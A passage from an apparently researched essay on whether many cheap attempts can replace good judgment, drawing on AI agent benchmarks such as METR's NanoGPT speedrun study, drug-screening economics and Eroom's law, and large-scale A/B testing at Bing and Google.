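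Combining the attempts can be better than picking one. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave eight finished runs to another copy of the model, which could look up the answers, search each run's record for keywords and read selected parts before writing its own answer. On BrowseComp, another web research test, a small model answered 27% of questions correctly in a single run and 59% correctly in at least one of eight runs. A majority vote got 33%, picking the most confident answer got 51%, and the combining agent got 56%. The combining step added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

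The advantage was much larger on long written answers, where each run may get a different part right. On a test of hard medical questions, the same model scored 8.7 in one run, 9.9 when the system picked its most confident answer, and 28.0 with the combining agent. The probability formulas above don't cover combined answers, because they assume the result is one of the N attempts.

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, applied selection to each step of a task. At every turn, one model suggests several actions, such as editing a file or running a test, and a second, stronger model chooses the one to carry out. They tested this on 89 command-line tasks.

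| Suggestions per turn | K2-Horizon, a large model | Qwen3.6, a smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.3% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| 8 | 76.7% | 55.2% |

The agents also needed 40–50% fewer turns, because the selector skipped unproductive actions and tended to choose ones that chained several commands together. But the models generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text as before. For the larger model, eight suggestions were no better than four.

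This probably does not count as search, because the selector chooses before anything has run and so must use judgment to predict which action will work. The selectors were also better at the tasks themselves, scoring 80–90% on them in public tests, so letting them do the work alone would probably have helped more. The method is useful when an agent cannot try things out, for example when it is working on somebody's own computer and has no second copy to experiment on. Extra suggestions from a fast model then help only if something with better judgment chooses among them.

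### Why a second run is worth less than the first

Even if an agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice won't double the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares improving a program to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree, while a robot picks faster but can reach only the lower branches. A second robot of the same height adds little because the first has already picked most of the apples it can reach.

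In their model, a share λ of the possible improvements is within the agent's reach. People find improvements at a rate r_H per dollar and agents at a rate r_A. After spending x_H on people and x_A on agents:

Improvements left = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and that $100,000 spent on people would find 63% of all the improvements. Then $20,000 buys 35% of the improvements from the agent or 18% from people. A second $20,000 would add only 5 points from the agent but 15 from people. At about $51,000, both would have found the same share. The best plan is to spend the first $18,000 or so on the agent and the rest on people.

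Extra attempts help less here because the agent has already found what it can find, whereas in the earlier formulas they help less because good results are rare. A new model that reaches higher will produce another burst of progress, and Cunningham and Shetty expect advances to come in these jumps. They are vague about how high agents could reach in March 2026, giving the equivalent of about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. They also assume that finding one improvement does not lead to others, which is a strong assumption about research.

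METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI's estimates of the hours behind each record. It then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and AI use over five days. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5, with a gain of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. The agents' contribution was small compared with the total value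 of human work on the contest, which METR put at about $250,000.

The optimizer's curse accounts for some of the zeros. Training times vary a little from run to run, and the agents kept whatever looked fastest. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress, but the gains vanished when METR re-ran their final programs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to settings. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from the two best models worth adopting, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models.

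The dollar figures are uncertain because they depend on what a 1% gain costs people. If it cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. METR also thinks that its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, though it doubts that a thriftier setup would have found much more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test the newer Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5. On a related contest, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap it measures, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. Agents have evidently improved since METR's tests, but nobody has yet estimated the improvement in dollars.

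Human records are also an incomplete basis for comparison. In an earlier note on the same contest, METR counted 77 records, four of which credited an AI, and rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate. The ideas behind recent human records were not much deeper, and the list omits failed attempts by both humans and AIs.

Joel Becker, also at METR, and a colleague think most tests err in the other direction. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* argues that benchmarks often stop AIs too early. It counts an AI's labour as adequate only if the AI can keep spending until it stops improving or has cost more than a person would. On WeirdML, a set of machine-learning puzzles, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would take a person a few hours. On PostTrainBench, which asks agents to improve a language model, agents get ten hours but typically quit after two to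 four, although longer runs tend to get better results.

Becker's best evidence is RE-Bench, METR's own set of research engineering tasks. Scores kept rising as the AIs made more attempts, although METR staff had expected them to level off quickly. The scores kept rising because an AI can see its score as it works on these tasks, and a simple program can run many attempts and keep the best.

This is less at odds with the apple-picking model than it seems, because RE-Bench tasks are fresh, while agents on the NanoGPT contest start from a program that dozens of people and a few AIs have already improved. One reader of Becker's post replied that the returns to best-of-N are probably logarithmic at best, so each doubling of the budget adds no more than the one before. Ten doublings would cost about a thousand times as much as the first attempt, while METR's contestants seemed to pay about the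 same for each 1% improvement. If the reader is right, a person eventually overtakes the agent, but on most benchmarks nobody has spent enough to find out when.

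## Drug screening and the quality of the test

Drug companies have spent decades making it cheaper to test compounds, so their record shows what happens when an industry becomes able to test far more options. It also shows how much the results depend on the quality of the test, because companies choose a compound years before they learn whether it helps patients.

### From a library to a medicine

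High-throughput screening is the drug industry's version of the pump rig. A company first picks a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. It then needs a large collection of compounds, called a library, and a test, called an assay, that gives a signal such as a glow when a compound acts on the target. Robots put a trace of each compound into its own tiny well, add the protein or some living cells, and record the signal.

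Hits are compounds that score above a threshold. Chemists retest them, discard the false positives, and make many variants of the rest to find leads, which are compounds that are potent enough, and have good enough other properties, to be worth developing. The best leads are tested in animals, and a few are then tested in people.

A physical screen usually covers at most about 2 million compounds, according to *vScreenML v2.0*. Companies can test up to a billion at once by attaching a DNA barcode to each compound and mixing them together, but many of the hits are inactive when chemists remake them without the DNA.

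The table follows 100 drugs that enter clinical trials. The figures for the three phases come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The time for the early stages comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of failed drugs.

| Stage | Tested on | Usual length | Drugs left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening, chemistry and animal tests | Up to about 2 million compounds | 3 to 6 years | 100 |
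| Phase I: is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 people | Several months | 70 |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 23 |
| Phase III: does it beat the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 6 |

Other estimates of the share of drugs entering trials that win approval range from 7.9% (*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*) to about 12% (Beasley 2026, *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*). So roughly 8 to 16 drugs have to enter trials for each one that reaches patients.

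The three phases add up to seven years at most, but the median time from first human dose to approval was 10 years in 2025. It was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) attributes the length to slow patient recruitment, long trials and gaps between trials. Better organisation could therefore shorten the administrative part of the wait.

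Estimates of the cost of one approved drug vary widely. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* cites an older figure of $2.6 billion and a newer average of about $879 million, based on data for 2000–2018. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the three phases at $671 million and 10.8 years, including the cost of failures. About three-quarters of development spending goes to drugs that fail, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

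Human testing costs the drug industry some $140 billion a year, Beasley reports. Companies launched 79 new substances worldwide in 2025, so the industry spent roughly $1.8 billion on human testing for each. This figure is crude because some of the money pays for testing old drugs on new diseases, but it shows that the price of a screening assay matters little compared with the cost of a wrong choice.

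### Cheaper screening and fewer drugs

Drug discovery did not have a golden age in the last decades of the twentieth century, even though trials became much faster and cheaper, which suggests that a lack of trials was not what held it back. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800 times through the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s, and testing a library against a protein costs a tenth of what it did in the mid-1990s.

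Over the same period, drugs became far more expensive to find. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about a hundredfold over sixty years. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady doubling of computing power) with "Moore" spelled backwards. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises their paper. Drugs that reached clinical trials had also become more likely to fail than in the 1970s.

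The 2012 paper gave several causes. New drugs have to beat good old ones that are now cheap, regulators have grown more cautious, and companies spent too freely when money was plentiful. The paper also argued that the industry trusted brute-force screening too much, and this is the cause relevant to the case for search.

The fall seems to have stopped around 2010. Scannell and Bosley saw a real rise in approvals from about 2012 and attributed it to drugs for certain cancers and rare diseases with a strong, simple genetic cause, for which laboratory tests predict effects in patients unusually well. According to *A Comparative Assessment of Approvals and Discontinuations of Systemic Antibiotics*, the FDA approved about 2 cancer and immune-system drugs a year between 1980 and 1992 and nearly 20 a year between 2016 and 2021. *Cancer medicines* also credits targeted cancer drugs with reversing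 the trend, but dates the reversal to the 1990s.

The share of sales that American drug companies spent on research rose from 11.9% in 2008 to 17.7% in 2019, according to *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*.

Recent evidence on productivity conflicts. IQVIA's productivity index combines success rates with the length and complexity of trials. Its *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) shows the index rising in 2024 because more Phase III trials succeeded. Applied Clinical Trials reports a further improvement in 2025, but the IQVIA Institute's own summary of that year says the improvement "was not sustained". The index also leaves out spending, so it does not directly extend Eroom's law. Productivity has probably stopped falling, but it is still far from recovering a hundredfold loss.

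### A slightly better test against ten times as many compounds

Scannell and Bosley built a model to explain how the tools could improve so much while the results got worse. In it, every compound has a true quality, which is how it would do in patients, and a score on the company's test. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two. Both are normally distributed, and the company advances every compound that scores above a threshold. Screening more compounds lets the company raise the threshold, for example from the top one in 1,000 to the top one in 10,000.

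Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the company's choices more than screening ten times as many compounds. In some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number screened. They suggest that most people in drug discovery would call a change of 0.1 small or impossible to detect, and a tenfold rise in screening large.

The formula for the best of many attempts gives much the same answer. With a correlation of 0.5, screening 10,000 compounds instead of 1,000 raises the expected quality of the chosen compound from 1.62 to 1.93 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.6, 1,000 compounds are enough to reach 1.94, so the better test has about the same effect as a library twelve times as large. Improving the test helps more when the test is poor. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 is equivalent to screening about 75 times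 as many compounds, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 is equivalent to screening only about four times as many.

Scannell and Bosley measure success differently, by the share of selected compounds that turn out to be good enough. Working their model through for three cases shows where the result holds:

| Compounds that are good enough | Compounds kept | Share of those kept that are good, r = 0.5 | Same test, ten times stricter | r = 0.6, same threshold |
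| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 35% | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.16% | 0.45% | 0.31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in a million | 2.0% | 3.5% | 5.4% |

When good compounds are very rare and the screen is small, screening more compounds helps more than using a better test, though over 99% of the compounds chosen fail either way. Once the screen is large, using a better test clearly helps more.

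Several mediocre tests in a row do not make up for the lack of a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of compounds are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good compound for every 14 screened. Two tests in a row at 0.7 find one for every 33, and three at 0.6 find one for every 70, yet both sequences still pass a larger share of bad compounds. Adding a test can even make the choices worse if it mostly repeats an earlier test and provides little information about patients.

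### Why the tests might have got worse

Scannell and Bosley's model shows what a fall in predictive validity would do, but not why it would happen. They hypothesize that good tests fall out of use because they succeed. When a laboratory model predicts well, companies use it to find effective drugs, and new drugs for that disease are no longer needed. Research then moves to diseases with poor models, and researchers keep using those models because they have nothing better.

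Antibiotics may be an example of a field with a good screening test, since a compound that kills bacteria in a dish has a fair chance of killing them in a patient. The FDA approved three new antibacterials a year from 1980 to 1992, but only 1.1 a year from 1997 to 2012. The rate has since recovered to 2. Poor sales also contributed to the fall, since doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve. Animal tests for stroke drugs are closer to the opposite extreme. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports no evidence that animal results in stroke carry over to patients, despite enormous investment.

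Scannell and Bosley also blame management. A company can count the compounds it screens each week and report the number to senior managers, but it can only make an educated guess at the predictive validity of a new mouse model. They point out that in the most productive decades, researchers often tried compounds on patients quite early. Those researchers tested few compounds and often designed the experiments badly, but they measured the effect on sick people, which is about as valid as a test can be.

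The model's arithmetic is easy to reproduce, and rebuttals of it are hard to find. The historical claim that average predictive validity has fallen is weaker. Measuring validity properly would mean giving a large number of compounds to people, including those that failed in the laboratory, which nobody can do. The claim therefore remains a hypothesis, and without such measurements it can be made to fit almost any history.

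Riccaboni (2012), in *Is There a Productivity Crisis in Pharmaceutical R&D?*, offers a rival explanation, a shift in what companies choose to research. The two explanations partly overlap, since a company that moves to a harder disease usually moves to worse tests as well. But a disease can be hard for other reasons. For instance, it may have so many causes that no single drug could do much about it, and then a better test would only show sooner that a drug fails.

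Two simplifications matter less. Scannell and Bosley use a normal distribution for convenience, and other distributions often gave similar results but sometimes different ones. They also consider only the early stages, where good compounds are rare.

A bigger gap, for the question of cheap labour, is that the model treats the number of trials and the quality of the test as separate, when a company could use cheap labour to improve the test. It could try hundreds of cell models against drugs whose effects on people are already known, and keep the cell models that rank those drugs correctly. Scannell and Bosley recommend something similar, using standard collections of known drugs for each disease. This is also a search, but it needs past clinical results to score the cell models, so it should work best in diseases that already have drugs.

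### Where brute force worked

Screening has produced medicines such as ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug that the FDA approved in 2012. The American company Vertex found a starting compound by screening more than 200,000 compounds on cells that carried the faulty protein behind the disease. Chemists then improved it and checked it on airway cells grown from patients. Cystic fibrosis comes from faults in a single gene, and researchers can see in patients' own cells whether the protein has started working. Scannell and Bosley would expect screening many compounds to work well for this sort of disease because the test was good.

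The largest searches now run on computers. In docking, a program tries each molecule in thousands of positions in the pocket of a three-dimensional model of the target and scores how well it fits. The molecules need not exist yet. *Protein Structure-Based Organic Chemistry-Driven Ligand Design from Ultralarge Chemical Spaces* reports that suppliers offer some 70 billion compounds that they can make to order and deliver within six to eight weeks. A more recent count, in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, is close to 100 billion, with more than 4 trillion others available on demand.

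In a well-known docking study, Lyu and colleagues screened 170 million molecules against two proteins, including AmpC, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy antibiotics. They had 44 of the candidates for AmpC made and tested, and discovered a new family of potent inhibitors, the phenolates, according to *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*. The search found a use for phenolates that no chemist had thought of. These compounds block the enzyme in a test tube, but they are still a long way from being medicines.

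Larger libraries seem to give better hits. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million on the same protein. The larger library yielded molecules that bound more tightly, and some of them switched the receptor on or off at low doses. None from the smaller library did so, but researchers tested only 34 of its molecules, too few for a firm comparison.

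Screening more molecules also gives bad ones more chances to score well, as with any flawed selector. Chemists deal with this partly by inspecting high-scoring molecules themselves. In *Virtual fragment screening for DNA repair inhibitors in vast chemical space*, a program scored 162 trillion arrangements of 249 million molecules against a DNA repair enzyme. The researchers had excluded a familiar chemical group because they wanted something new. They then grouped the best 10,000 of the 14 million smallest molecules by similarity, inspected the top 500 groups by eye, and picked 29 molecules to test.

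### AI-designed drugs in people

Docking and AI design both produce molecules that bind to a target, but how those molecules do in people is a separate question, which trials have begun to answer. Jayatunga and colleagues searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI drug companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 had passed Phase I and 4 of 10 had passed Phase II. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, gives newer figures for small drug companies, based on programmes that IQVIA had checked for AI use.

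| Phase | AI-discovered drugs to 2023 | AI-enabled drugs at small companies, latest three years | Usual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 75% | 40–65% |
| II | 4 of 10 (40%) | On par with similar companies | About 40% |
| III | No record | Too few to analyse | |

The samples are small. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%, so it is not yet clear whether AI raises or lowers the Phase II success rate. Roland also calls the newer group "relatively small" and says that success rates across the whole industry have not changed. The Phase I advantage looks large compared with the usual 40–65% but modest compared with the FDA's figure of 70%.

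*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers the most natural explanation. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it, while Phase II tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules, but its choice of targets looks no better than anyone else's. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a less flattering explanation from Andreas Bender and colleagues, who say that most AI programmes work on familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems were less likely anyway. Separating the two explanations requires comparing AI drugs with ordinary drugs for the same targets.

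A higher Phase I pass rate saves a company relatively little if the Phase II pass rate stays the same. If 40% of drugs pass Phase II, a company needs an average of 2.5 Phase II trials for each drug that reaches Phase III, whatever the Phase I pass rate. Raising the Phase I pass rate from 50% to 85% cuts the number of Phase I trials needed for that drug from five to about three. Phase I trials are the smallest and quickest, so the company saves about two of its cheapest trials. This may be why the Boston Consulting Group judged the net effect positive but modest in an analysis described by ProMarket.

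As of mid-November 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, on which the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027. In a direct comparison, it cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients after 16 weeks, against 14% for Sotyktu, a rival pill, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Sotyktu blocks the same protein, TYK2, and has been on sale since 2022, so researchers already knew the target worked and only had to search for a better molecule. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

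Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a stronger test of AI's judgment because AI chose the target as well as designing the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to a finished compound, compared with the usual four to five years. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, in which patients tolerated the drug and the higher doses improved their breathing more. A trial of that size can suggest that a drug works but can't establish it.

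Other candidates have failed where the model predicts trouble. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed little efficacy and that Exscientia dropped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested its target was poor. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

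### Choosing the target and waiting for patients

Screening cannot determine which target to screen against. Companies often choose targets based on published research, much of it done on rodents and much of it wrong. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes two attempts to check such research. Scientists at Bayer looked at 57 of the company's projects and found major discrepancies with the published data in more than two-thirds. Another team tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six. A company that screens a billion compounds against a target from one of the other 47 may well find one that works on a protein that has little to do with the disease.

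The choice of disease model matters as much. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often sense which models predict well but let cost, convenience or fashion overrule their judgment. They advise scientists to trust that judgment more, even if it means screening a tenth as many compounds. By the arithmetic above, being able to tell a model with a predictive validity of 0.6 from one with 0.5 is worth as much as screening twelve times as many compounds. Cheap trials make this foresight more valuable, as the judgment camp would predict. AI might one day supply it, and rentosertib is an early attempt at this.

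Choosing better drug candidates would help far more than making more of them. Szalay, writing for the OECD, calculates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at each step would halve the cost of a project. At the FDA's pass rates, the same cut in all three phases would raise the number of drugs that get through from about 6 in 100 to about 15. Pearlman (2026) argues in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* that cheap drug ideas will only lengthen the queue for Phase II, and cites the biotech investor Bruce Booth, who makes a similar point.

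How long a trial takes depends partly on the disease. Psoriasis can change quickly, and zasocitinib began to outperform the rival drug within about eight weeks. When a disease takes years to progress, a trial that measures the real outcome takes years too. Researchers can shorten the trial by measuring something earlier, as the rentosertib trial did with lung capacity, but then they are again relying on a proxy and need to know how well it predicts survival. Detecting rare side effects takes many patients as well as time.

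The most ambitious way to avoid waiting for a trial's result is to simulate the trial. In July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT simulated a late-stage trial of del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscle disease, and predicted that patients would barely benefit. Novartis had expected the drug to earn up to $5 billion a year, and its shares fell 11% when the real trial missed its goal in September. Beasley reports that five of six such predictions were correct. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in nine, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. A simulation takes a month or less, but its makers can't check its prediction until the real trial ends. They will need many more finished trials to compare with their predictions before a company can safely drop a drug because of a simulation.

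## A/B testing and start-ups: business by experiment

While a drug company waits years to learn whether a compound helps patients, an online shop can learn within weeks, from customers' actual purchases, whether a new checkout page sells more. Cheap trials should therefore have a better chance of replacing foresight here than in almost any other part of business.

### What a test uses up

An A/B test is a randomised trial on a website or app. The company assigns each visitor at random to group A, which sees the existing page, or group B, which sees the new one. Beforehand, it chooses a metric, such as the conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy something), and a decision rule, usually to adopt the new page if the metric improves by more than luck would easily explain. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the page.

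The number of users this takes follows from a rule of thumb in Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), *Power Analysis is Essential*:

Users in each group ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest change the company wants to detect. With that many users, the test detects a real change of that size 80% of the time. If the new page makes no difference, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time.

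*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives the 16 from those two percentages. A result counts as significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark 80% of the time, a real effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The difference between the averages of two groups of n users has a variance of 2σ²/n, so n must be at least 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ². The factor 2 × 2.8² is about 15.7, which rounds to 16.

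Suppose 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and the shop wants to detect a 5% relative improvement, to 5.25%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), here 0.0475, and δ is 0.0025. The rule gives about 122,000 users in each group. To detect a 1% relative improvement, the shop would need 25 times as many, or about three million in each group.

So a test costs little money but needs many visitors. A shop with a million visitors a month can run four tests of the first kind each month if every visitor takes part in only one. Large companies run more tests by putting each user in many at once. In 2013, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had over 250 tests running on a typical day, with almost every user in about 15 of them, and Microsoft regularly checked for tests that interfered with one another.

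AI labour makes it cheaper to produce versions of a page but doesn't bring in more visitors to test them on. An AI could write a thousand versions of the checkout page in an afternoon. Each visitor can see only one version, so testing them all to the same standard would take 122 million visitors, or ten years of the shop's traffic. If the shop split one month's visitors among the versions, each would get 1,000 visitors, enough to detect only a change of about 55% or more.

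### How often ideas work

Companies that run many tests know how often their ideas succeed. Kohavi and colleagues collected published estimates of the share of tested ideas that truly improved the metric the company cared about, and calculated how many apparent successes would be flukes:

| Company | Ideas that work | Apparent successes that are flukes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% |
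| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Google Ads, Netflix, Booking.com | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

These figures are rough because the companies count successes differently. The Microsoft figure goes back to Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*. The last column is calculated from the second, given that the tests detect 80% of the good ideas and 2.5% of the useless ones look like improvements by chance.

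People thought every one of these ideas worth building, but a 10% success rate doesn't by itself show that their judgment was poor. If only one in a hundred of the ideas people think of would work, a team whose tested ideas work one time in ten is choosing very well. To judge the team, we would need to know whether the ideas it rejected were worse than the ones it tested.

In one part of Bing, human raters score ideas offline before any live test, and about 20% of the ideas fail at this stage. According to *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), the raters' scores seem to have little relation to how ideas do in live tests, so the rejected ideas may be as good as the rest. The paper also cites the view of Bing's experimenters that "we are poor at assessing the value of ideas", and notes that some of their best ideas came from unexpected places.

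Experts did much better when asked to estimate the effect of rounding the corners of a website's buttons. In 2023 three marketing researchers reported that this change raised clicks by 55% in a test with 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues doubted the result and asked people with A/B testing experience to guess the true effect. Among the 87 who had worked on more than ten tests, the median guess was 0.1% and the highest was 8.2%. Three new tests, with over seven million users in total, then measured effects of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%. The combined estimate was 0.21%, and the true effect could still be zero.

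The original test had fewer than 500 users in each group, but it would have needed more than 516,000 to detect a 2% change. In a test that small, only an enormous fluke could have passed as significant, an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. Even the new tests were too small to answer the question. The largest, at SeaWorld in Orlando, had only a 39% chance of detecting an effect of 0.21%.

The experienced testers were right because they knew that few changes to a button do much. Airbnb's search team ran 250 tests over a year and a half and raised conversion by 6% in total, and each successful test added 0.3% on average. Experts can therefore predict the typical result quite well, but this helps them little in finding the rare idea that does far better.

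### Many small tests or a few large ones

A company with limited traffic has to decide whether to test a few ideas thoroughly or many ideas roughly. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) showed that the better choice depends on how the value of ideas is distributed.

In one model of A/B testing, a firm has a list of ideas and a fixed number of users to divide among them. A test measures an idea's value with random error that shrinks as the test gets more users. The firm then adopts every idea whose expected value, given its test result, is positive.

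If nearly all ideas are slightly good or slightly bad, a small test is almost worthless because its result is too noisy to change the firm's mind. The firm should run large tests on a few ideas. But if a handful of ideas are worth far more than the rest, even a small test will reveal them. The firm should then run a small test of every idea and accept that it will misjudge many of the ones that matter little.

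Many small tests are better than a few large ones when the tail exponent, α, is below 3, and worse when it is above 3. The exponent measures how quickly large effects become rare. When α is 3, effects twice as large are eight times rarer.

To find out which case applied at Bing, Azevedo and colleagues analysed 1,466 tests with an average of about 19 million users each. Their main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. Most ideas changed it by a few hundredths of a percent or less, but the best raised it by 1.5%. Engineers valued a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimated α was 1.15, so an effect twice as large was only about 2.2 times as rare. The average idea was very slightly harmful, so adopting everything without testing would have made Bing worse. A later version of the paper, quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8%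 of the past gains to the top 2% of ideas.

A test with one million users would have provided an estimated 75% of the value of a test with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would have raised the gains by about 18%, if the extra ideas were as good as the others.

Bing's A/B tests are some of the best evidence in business for search. Good judgment about which ideas to test seems to have added little there, while more ideas would have added a lot. If an AI could supply ideas as good as the engineers', Bing could use thousands of them. Drug screening offers nearly the opposite lesson, since a slightly better test is often worth more than screening ten times as many compounds. The difference arises partly because Bing tests the real product on real users, so its errors are mostly random noise, whereas a drug screen's errors come largely from measuring the wrong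 thing. Bing can also adopt every good idea it finds, while a drug company can afford to take only a few compounds into trials.

The result may not apply everywhere. Even a small test at Bing has a million users, as many as the online shop gets in a month. Azevedo and colleagues also warn that Bing is a large, mature product and that other settings may have different tails.

The other reason matters more for foresight. They repeated the analysis with two metrics of users' long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important. The estimated α was about 4 for both, which is in the range where a few large tests are better. These metrics are so hard to change that engineers base most decisions on short-run ones. The estimates are also less reliable, because the tests provide little information about long-run engagement. If they are right, the case for many small tests holds for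 short-run metrics but is weaker for the long-run ones that the company cares about most.

### When the quick result is wrong

Quick results can also mislead, and the best-documented example is online advertising. If a search engine shows more ads, clicks and revenue rise that week. But if the ads are poor, people may gradually learn to ignore them, which advertisers call ads blindness. A two-week test would record the extra clicks but miss most of this learning.

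A made-up example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose extra ads raise clicks from 100 to 110 a day at first, but users who see them for three months become 10% less willing to click on any ad. Clicks then fall to 99 a day, so the company is showing more ads and getting fewer clicks than when it started.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a method developed at Google to measure this learning. Running the test for longer and watching clicks was not enough, because the learning is small compared with the immediate effect of the extra ads, and that effect varies with the seasons and with other changes to the system.

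Their solution was to end the test by showing everyone the same version. For about three months, one group sees the new version and the other sees the usual one. Then both see the usual one. If the first group now clicks less than the other, the cause must be what its members learned during the three months, since nothing else differs between the groups.

The first experiment gives no answer until the three months are over, so a second runs alongside it. Each day, the second experiment shows the new version to a fresh random set of users who have otherwise seen only the usual one. Comparing them with the people who have seen the new version all along shows users' learning as it happens. In ten such studies, users' willingness to click rose or fell gradually towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen.

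Google acted on the results. In 2011 it changed the formula that decides which ads appear, to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Short-term tests alone might have led it to show more ads.

The Google team then built a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from the quality of the ads, so that engineers don't have to wait three months for a result. Each data point for the model came from a study lasting about three months, so the team had very little data. The model worked for many changes to the ads system, but changes to the look of the page were much harder to predict. Google replaced foresight with measurement only after somebody suspected that users were learning and the company had spent years running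 slow trials.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

Economists have a general version of Google's method. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term results into one prediction of the long-term result. A researcher uses data on people whose long-term outcomes are known to estimate how those outcomes depend on the short-term ones. The researcher then runs a new experiment, measures only the short-term outcomes, and uses the estimated relationship to predict the long-term ones.

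Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme at several sites in California, where nine years of results were available for comparison. They report that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than when they used the long-term data directly.

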